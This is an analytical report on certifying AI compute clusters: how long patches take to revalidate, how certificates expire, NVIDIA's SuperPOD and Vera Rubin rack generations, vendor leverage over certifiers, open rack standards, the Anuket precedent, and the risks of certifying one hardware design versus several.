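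Even after a patch passes on the copy, the operator may not be able to update the main cluster at once. All the servers in a training job usually need the same version of the collective library, so the job has to stop while they change. In the largest clusters, the next interruption is probably less than an hour away, so the operator could prepare the update and switch then. A new version may also change the numerical results slightly, so researchers partway through a months-long run may prefer to keep the old one. The certificate then needs a condition that protects the cluster until the run ends.

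### Expiry dates

An expiry date limits how long a forgotten certificate can mislead buyers. This is especially useful because manufacturers seem disinclined to withdraw certificates over flaws. *sec-certs* found 43 Common Criteria certificates that had lasted less than a year, probably because their manufacturers ended them early. Only two of those products had a publicly known flaw.

NIST can remove a flawed version of an encryption module from the module's certificate once the laboratory's submission for the corrected version is complete. Until then, the flawed version may be the only validated one. A cluster certifier should mark the flawed version as unsafe as soon as the flaw is confirmed, even if no approved replacement exists.

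Expiry also causes trouble when many certificates end together. FedRAMP's *Status of Crypto Modules in Historical Status* (2022) reports that NIST moved many validated modules to "historical" status on 1 July 2022 because of new key-exchange rules it had published in 2018. According to Lawlor, every certificate under the older standard, FIPS 140-2, expires on 22 September 2026. A shared deadline pushes manufacturers to seek certification at the same time, and the long queue gives certifiers a reason to check less carefully.

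For a cluster, the version list might expire after 90 days, to match the quarterly driver fixes, and the upper layer might expire after a year. The certifier should stagger expiry dates across sites. It should also publish its review times, since an operator that applies on time shouldn't lose its certificate because the certifier is slow.

### Whether AI agents would help

AI agents that write and test code could shorten revalidation, but they could also make updates more frequent. If they halve both $V$ and $T$, the certified version is current for the same share of the time as before.

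They can't speed up every part of $V$. Suppose that a 21-day revalidation consists of 3 days of running tests on the cluster and 18 days of writing tests, studying results and preparing documents. If agents do the second part ten times as fast, revalidation takes:

$$V = 3 + \frac{18}{10} = 4.8 \text{ days}$$

With monthly updates, the certified version is then current 84 per cent of the time, up from 30 per cent. If agents also cause updates to arrive every 10 days, the share falls to 52 per cent. With an update every 3 days it is zero, however fast the agents are, because they cannot shorten a test that has to run for 24 hours. The design owner can prevent this by continuing to release bundles monthly, though this leaves some improvements unused.

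Security fixes are harder to delay than other patches. AI agents will probably find more security flaws, and attackers can use similar agents to compare a patched program with the old version and work out what the patch fixed. Each day spent revalidating a patch then becomes more dangerous, even if revalidation takes fewer days.

Amazon's module spent 87 per cent of its time on the FIPS 140 list waiting for someone to start the review. This suggests that agents might help most by checking submissions for gaps and contradictions, so that the few human reviewers can spend their time on difficult questions. Agents would be less trustworthy as the only judges of another agent's patch, because the patch would pass if both misunderstood a requirement in the same way. A certifier should therefore write some of its tests independently and keep them from whoever writes the patch, whether a person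 or an agent.

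## Carrying a certificate across hardware generations and chip makers

A new generation of accelerators usually brings new servers, switches and racks, and often needs more power and a different cooling system. NVIDIA updates its data-centre GPUs every year, so a certifier may have to judge the next design before anyone has much experience with the current one. Many developers also use chips from several makers, each with its own servers, networks and software.

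### What changes between generations

In 2025 NVIDIA issued three SuperPOD designs in under eight weeks. The eighth version of its design for B200 servers is dated 24 April (NVIDIA, 2025). The B300 design followed on 29 May and the GB200 design on 16 June. The GB200 design uses whole racks in which NVLink joins 72 GPUs, so each rack works almost like one large server. The scalable unit in the B300 and GB200 designs is more than twice as large as in the B200 design.

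| System | Date | Size of unit | GPUs in unit | Power per rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | April 2025 | 32 servers | 256 | – |
| B300 | May 2025 | 72 servers | 576 | About 56 kW |
| GB200 | June 2025 | 8 racks | 576 | 120–140 kW |
| Rubin NVL8 | April 2026 | 72 servers | 576 | About 225 kW |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Announced January 2026 | 14 racks | 1,008 | 180–220 kW |

The size of the GB200 unit comes from *NVIDIA DGX SuperPOD GB200 Reference Architecture*, a summary of NVIDIA's document. The power figures for the GB200 and Vera Rubin racks come from SemiAnalysis's *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026). The last row describes a complete SuperPOD as NVIDIA announced it. NVIDIA doesn't appear to have published a full SuperPOD design for that rack.

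A certificate for "one scalable unit" would be ambiguous. The abstract of NVIDIA's B300 design gives 64 servers per unit, but the design itself has 72. For the Rubin NVL8, Boyle's *NVIDIA DGX SuperPOD Sets the Stage for Rubin-Based Systems* describes a cluster of 64 servers, but the document that followed in April has units of 72. Other manufacturers sell the Vera Rubin rack in groups of different sizes. GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* describes a group of 8 racks, while Supermicro uses 16.

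Product names can also be misleading, so a certificate should list part numbers and quantities. NVIDIA first called the Vera Rubin rack NVL144, because each of its 72 GPUs contains two computing chips, and renamed it NVL72 in late December 2025. It now uses NVL144 for a future rack with 144 GPUs.

The GB200 and Vera Rubin racks belong to the same family, which NVIDIA calls Oberon, and they hold the same number of GPUs. Chu and colleagues nevertheless describe changes that would make many old test results useless:

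| Part | GB200 and GB300 | Vera Rubin NVL72 | What to test again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busbar, which carries power to the servers | 2,900 amps | Over 5,000 amps, cooled by liquid | Heat and leaks at full load |
| Cooling of the servers | 85% liquid, 15% air | Liquid only | What happens when the flow stops |
| Connections inside each server | Cables | Circuit boards that plug together | Whether every board is fully seated |
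| NVLink wires | Each pair carries signals one way | Each pair carries signals both ways at once | Errors on every link |

The new rack also needs a new security analysis. NVIDIA's reference version contains BlueField-4, a network device with a full server processor and its own management controller. BlueField-4 can control both the network cards that carry traffic between accelerators and the connection to the outside, so an attacker who took it over might reach both networks.

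The parts of a certificate that don't depend on the chip can carry over. They include staff vetting, the building's walls and the cap on outgoing traffic. An inspector would still have to trace the cables again, since a new rack may have a route that the old one didn't.

### How much time a certificate has

NVIDIA's roadmap of March 2026 has Rubin in 2026, an improved Rubin Ultra in 2027 and a new architecture, Feynman, in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026). Each chip would therefore lead NVIDIA's range for about a year. If a chip leads for $L$ months, certification takes $V$ months and the certifier starts $E$ months before launch, the certified design is the newest one for:

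$$L + E - V \text{ months}$$

The result can't exceed $L$ or fall below zero. With $L$ at 12 months, it gives:

| Certification takes | Starting at launch | Starting six months before launch |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 9 months | 3 months | 9 months |
| 12 months | None | 6 months |

Operators are unlikely to wait that long. NVIDIA reports that its largest cloud partners put Vera Rubin systems into production in about a month, twice as fast as the previous generation (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026)). If certification began at launch and took nine months, such a cluster could run uncertified for eight months.

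However, a certificate keeps its value when a faster chip appears. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that, according to NVIDIA, customers renewing rentals of its older Hopper chips agreed to pay up to twice the original rate. Chu and colleagues note that most cloud companies spread the cost of their equipment over five or six years. A certificate issued nine months after launch would still cover 85 per cent of a five-year life. The short period before a faster chip appears mainly hurts developers that want to train their most valuable models on the newest chips.

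Roadmaps can also mislead a certifier about when to start. NVIDIA planned to put Rubin Ultra in a new 144-GPU rack called Kyber. In July 2026, SemiAnalysis reported that the rack had slipped by more than a year, to 2028 (The News International, *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028*, 2026). *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) attributes the delay to a large circuit board in the middle of the rack. NVIDIA replied that its roadmap was intact but didn't address Kyber (Shilov, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, 2026).

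A certifier that spent the spring writing tests for Kyber would have written them for the wrong rack. If Rubin Ultra goes into the existing Oberon rack instead, more of the Vera Rubin certificate might carry over. It would be sensible to write the general requirements early but wait to write the detailed tests until the vendor can deliver a sample.

### Testing before launch

A certifier has enough time for early testing if it can get the hardware. NVIDIA presented Rubin in January 2026 and began shipping the Vera Rubin racks in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to NVIDIA (2026). A certifier with access to early machines could have done most of its work in the six to nine months in between.

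Only the vendor can supply those machines. NVIDIA published the Rubin NVL8 design in April, months before the first production racks. At that point, an outside certifier could have tested the design only on early chips from NVIDIA.

This gives the vendor power over the certifier. The vendor can send samples late, or send them first to a certifier it expects to be lenient. It can also require the certifier to keep bad results secret, or tune its product to the tests. These problems are worse than in ordinary vendor-run certification because buyers may believe the certifier is independent.

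A large buyer could reduce this power by requiring in its purchase contract that the vendor send samples to the certifier on the same day as to its biggest customers, and let the certifier publish failures once the product is on sale. Governments could set the same conditions for their own purchases. A small certifier acting alone would have little to bargain with.

Early samples can also differ from the final product. NVIDIA first announced 13 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth for Rubin and later raised the target to 22. Chu and colleagues expected the first shipments to be closer to 20 because memory makers were struggling to reach the target. In February 2026 NVIDIA was still deciding whether to use a cheaper material in some of the rack's circuit boards. Firmware is even more likely to change before launch.

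The early result should therefore support only a provisional certificate. After launch, the certifier would choose a few production machines to buy or borrow and repeat the tests that a late change could affect. It would also collect new reference values for attestation, since those from the samples would probably no longer match. If six months of a nine-month process took place before launch, the full certificate would arrive three months after launch.

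The power setting has to match too. Buyers can run each Rubin GPU at up to 2,300 watts, or at a more efficient setting of 1,800 watts. The higher setting raises the rack's power by about 20 per cent but its speed by much less. A cluster that passed its cooling test at 1,800 watts might overheat if the operator later changed the setting, even if every part and software version stayed the same.

### Which chips frontier developers use

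Frontier developers rely on more than one chip maker. Google trains its Gemini models on its own TPUs, and its cloud business also rents out Vera Rubin racks. Microsoft has designed an AI chip but also buys Rubin. Amazon makes Trainium chips and has its own version of the Vera Rubin rack with a different network card.

Anthropic said in October 2025 that it used Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and NVIDIA's GPUs. The same month, OpenAI, a large user of NVIDIA's chips, agreed to install six gigawatts of AMD accelerators, starting in the second half of 2026. Neither company appears to publish how much of its work runs on each kind of chip.

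None of these companies is known to build its clusters entirely to a published design. Google and Amazon run their own chips in racks they designed themselves. Meta buys NVIDIA's switch chips but puts them in a switch of its own design, which runs Meta's own operating system (Mitchell, 2026, *Nvidia backs open standards for AI factory builds*). Chu and colleagues expected xAI to replace most of the optical links between its switches with copper cables.

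NVIDIA has reduced this variety in the Vera Rubin generation. In the GB300, buyers could redesign much of the front half of each server. In the Vera Rubin servers, they can change only three modules: the power supply, the BlueField-4 network device and the management equipment. Any replacement must fit NVIDIA's dimensions. Chu and colleagues expect most large cloud companies to replace BlueField-4, so its users would mainly be CoreWeave and smaller providers.

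These remaining differences may not matter much for a performance certificate, but they matter a lot for a security certificate. The management equipment includes the server's security chip and management controller, and the network device handles outgoing traffic. If a certifier approved NVIDIA's design once, a large cloud company could conform to nearly all of it and still differ in the parts an attacker would try first.

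A certifier could approve the common part of the rack once and analyse each company's own modules separately. Or it could approve a company's private design in confidence and check all that company's sites against it. The second option seems more practical for TPUs and Trainium, since one company controls each design and may run dozens of identical racks. In either case, the certifier should publish the requirements so that buyers can compare certificates for different chips.

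### Open rack designs

In October 2026 NVIDIA gave the main designs for its Vera Rubin racks and servers to the Open Compute Project, an industry body that publishes hardware designs. The designs follow version 1.2 of MGX, NVIDIA's modular standard for servers and racks. According to IT-Online, MGX 1.2 covers racks of up to 250 kilowatts, including the busbar, the liquid-cooling connections that join when a server slides into place, and the bays for network cards and other devices.

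MGX 1.2 lets more manufacturers make compatible racks, so buyers depend less on any one rack maker, and a certifier could test the power and cooling connections once for all these racks. Buyers still depend on NVIDIA almost as much as before, because it supplies the accelerators and the NVLink chips that join them. The published descriptions don't mention firmware or security requirements.

AMD's Helios rack uses a wider format that Meta gave to the Open Compute Project in 2025. Its parts list is likely to vary more than NVIDIA's. Chu and colleagues explain that NVIDIA buys all the main memory for its Vera Rubin servers, while AMD leaves about half of the memory in a Helios rack to the companies that assemble it. Two assemblers could deliver racks with the same accelerators but different memory modules, so a certifier would have to list every approved module or set a test for new ones.

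Two other specifications published at the same event are closer to neutral. NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Meta wrote a common plan for the building's power, cooling and layout. Google, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA wrote requirements for how a large site should behave when the grid voltage is disturbed. The site has to stay connected and return to nearly full load in less than two seconds.

The two-second rule applies to any chip, and a tester can check it with a meter and a clock. It could stay in a certificate for many generations of hardware. The building plan is only at version 0.7, so its requirements may still change.

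### How Anuket fared

The telecom industry has gone further towards designs that don't name specific parts. Network operators wanted software from many suppliers to run on any operator's servers, so they agreed on what those servers must be able to do. More than thirty operators and suppliers had joined the effort by June 2020, and in early 2021 it merged with a related testing project to form Anuket.

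Anuket's *Architecture Requirements* sets minimum values instead of naming products. A server must have at least two processors with 20 cores each, network ports of at least 10 gigabits per second (25 for demanding work), and support for secure boot. Operators could test a system against the requirements and earn a badge, as described in *Anuket Assured Workload Badge* from LF Networking, the part of the Linux Foundation that hosts the project. Under Anuket's policy for technology that doesn't yet conform, the test may give a warning, or an error that could prevent a badge.

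This approach lets an operator change suppliers without rewriting the standard. But minimum values also become outdated. The network cards in a B300 server are 32 times as fast as Anuket's higher minimum, so a buyer would learn nothing from knowing that an AI cluster meets it. A required ratio, such as equal capacity on both sides of every leaf switch, would stay useful for longer.

Some requirements also can't be tested as written. One is that the platform "MUST NOT contain back door entries", and the column for further details contains only "Not detailed". The certifier has to take the supplier's word or invent a test, whereas a parts list at least gives the certifier particular firmware to examine.

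Anuket's specifications have been more successful than the project itself. The GSMA, the trade body for mobile operators, adopted them as official documents, and Sylva, another telecom project, builds on them. Yet in late 2024 Anuket's steering committee struggled to reach a quorum, according to LF Networking's *LFN Project Updates*. Only four groups were still active, two writing specifications and two working on tests and other software. A release planned for that December came out the following March.

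Cohen, who chaired the committee in 2025, wrote that participation had declined and that the project couldn't continue for long with the resources it had. That year Anuket stopped work on its reference implementations, the working examples of how to build a conforming system. LF Networking's *2025 Year In Review* (2026) presents this as a way to focus on the specifications and tests that others use most. That may be right, since Sylva now builds working systems from them. But without its own implementations, Anuket depends on other projects to discover whether its requirements work in practice.

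A similar scheme for AI clusters would have fewer operators to share the work, and the hardware would change faster. It would need permanent paid staff, perhaps funded by certification fees. It should also keep at least one working cluster, because engineers who only edit a document may not notice a requirement that nobody can meet.

### Where uniformity helps

Identical clusters are easier to build and maintain. NVIDIA sold the first generation of this rack in two layouts, but offers the Vera Rubin version in only one. NVIDIA says the new servers take five minutes to assemble instead of two hours. The simpler design may be one reason cloud companies put the racks into production so quickly, although they had also learned from the previous generation.

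An operator with identical clusters also needs fewer spare parts. Suppose it expects ten failures of a part before the next delivery and wants at least a 97 per cent chance that its stock will last. If failures are independent, it needs 16 spares. If it splits its servers equally between two designs with different parts, it expects five failures of each part and needs ten spares of each, or 20 in total.

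Sharing designs across sites also saves the certifier work. In the earlier example, approving a design takes 2,000 hours and checking a site takes 200, so 20 sites with one design take 6,000 hours. A second design raises the total to 8,000, while a separate design for every site would raise it to 44,000. Approving two designs instead of one therefore keeps most of the saving.

### Shared flaws and dependence on one supplier

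The disadvantage is that a single fault can affect every cluster. Chu and colleagues report that the roughly 5,000 copper cables at the back of each Blackwell rack have caused reliability problems across many installations. NVIDIA kept the same number of cables in Vera Rubin, so some of these problems may return. One part can also delay a whole generation. Every buyer that planned to use the delayed Kyber rack has to wait for the same circuit board.

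Production is also concentrated. Chu and colleagues found only three companies that can assemble Vera Rubin servers automatically: Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron. Smaller manufacturers can buy from them or assemble by hand. An attacker who bribed staff at one of the three might be able to tamper with servers bound for many customers.

Uniformity also gives the supplier more power over prices. NVIDIA's gross margin was 74.8 per cent in the quarter to October 2026, so the products it sold cost it about a quarter of their price. Chu and colleagues estimated that a Vera Rubin GPU costs a large cloud company about 15 per cent more per hour in capital than AMD's competing chip. This doesn't prove that NVIDIA overcharges, since the chips differ in speed and demand is very high. But a certificate available for only one maker's chips would make it harder for buyers to refuse a price increase.

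Large buyers still have some power. NVIDIA dropped a temporary substitute for Kyber after customers objected, according to the reports of the delay. Google and Microsoft have their own chips, which must help in such negotiations. Smaller cloud companies have less choice, particularly those that need NVIDIA's financial help to buy its equipment. They are also the most likely to build to its published design, so a certificate tied to that design would restrict them most.

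### Certifying two or three designs

A certifier can limit both problems by approving more than one design. Suppose each design has a probability $p$ of developing a flaw in a given year that is serious enough to suspend all its certificates. Suppose there is also a probability $s$ of a flaw in something that all the designs share, such as the Linux kernel. The chance that all $n$ designs lose their certificates at some point in the year is then:

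$$s + (1-s)\,p^n$$

The table uses invented values of 10 per cent for $p$ and 2 per cent for $s$, because nobody has enough experience with certified clusters to measure either. The last column is for 20 sites.

| Designs | Chance that all are suspended | Chance that at least one is suspended | Hours of certification work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.8% | 11.8% | 6,000 |
| 2 | 3.0% | 20.6% | 8,000 |
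| 3 | 2.1% | 28.6% | 10,000 |

Adding a second design reduces risk much more than adding a third, because with three designs nearly all the remaining risk comes from the parts they share. A third might still be worth the cost if it gives buyers another supplier. Before approving it, the certifier should check how different it is from the first two. Chips from rival makers can use memory from the same factory, and their servers may contain the same management controller.

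Running one model on two kinds of cluster, however, makes theft easier, because an attacker only has to break into one of them. For theft, the third column therefore matters more than the second. A developer that needs secrecy above all should keep each model's weights on as few designs as possible, even if it owns several. This is hard for a developer that serves the same model on TPUs, Trainium and GPUs. It would need a security certificate for all three, and its weights would be only as safe as they are on the least secure design.
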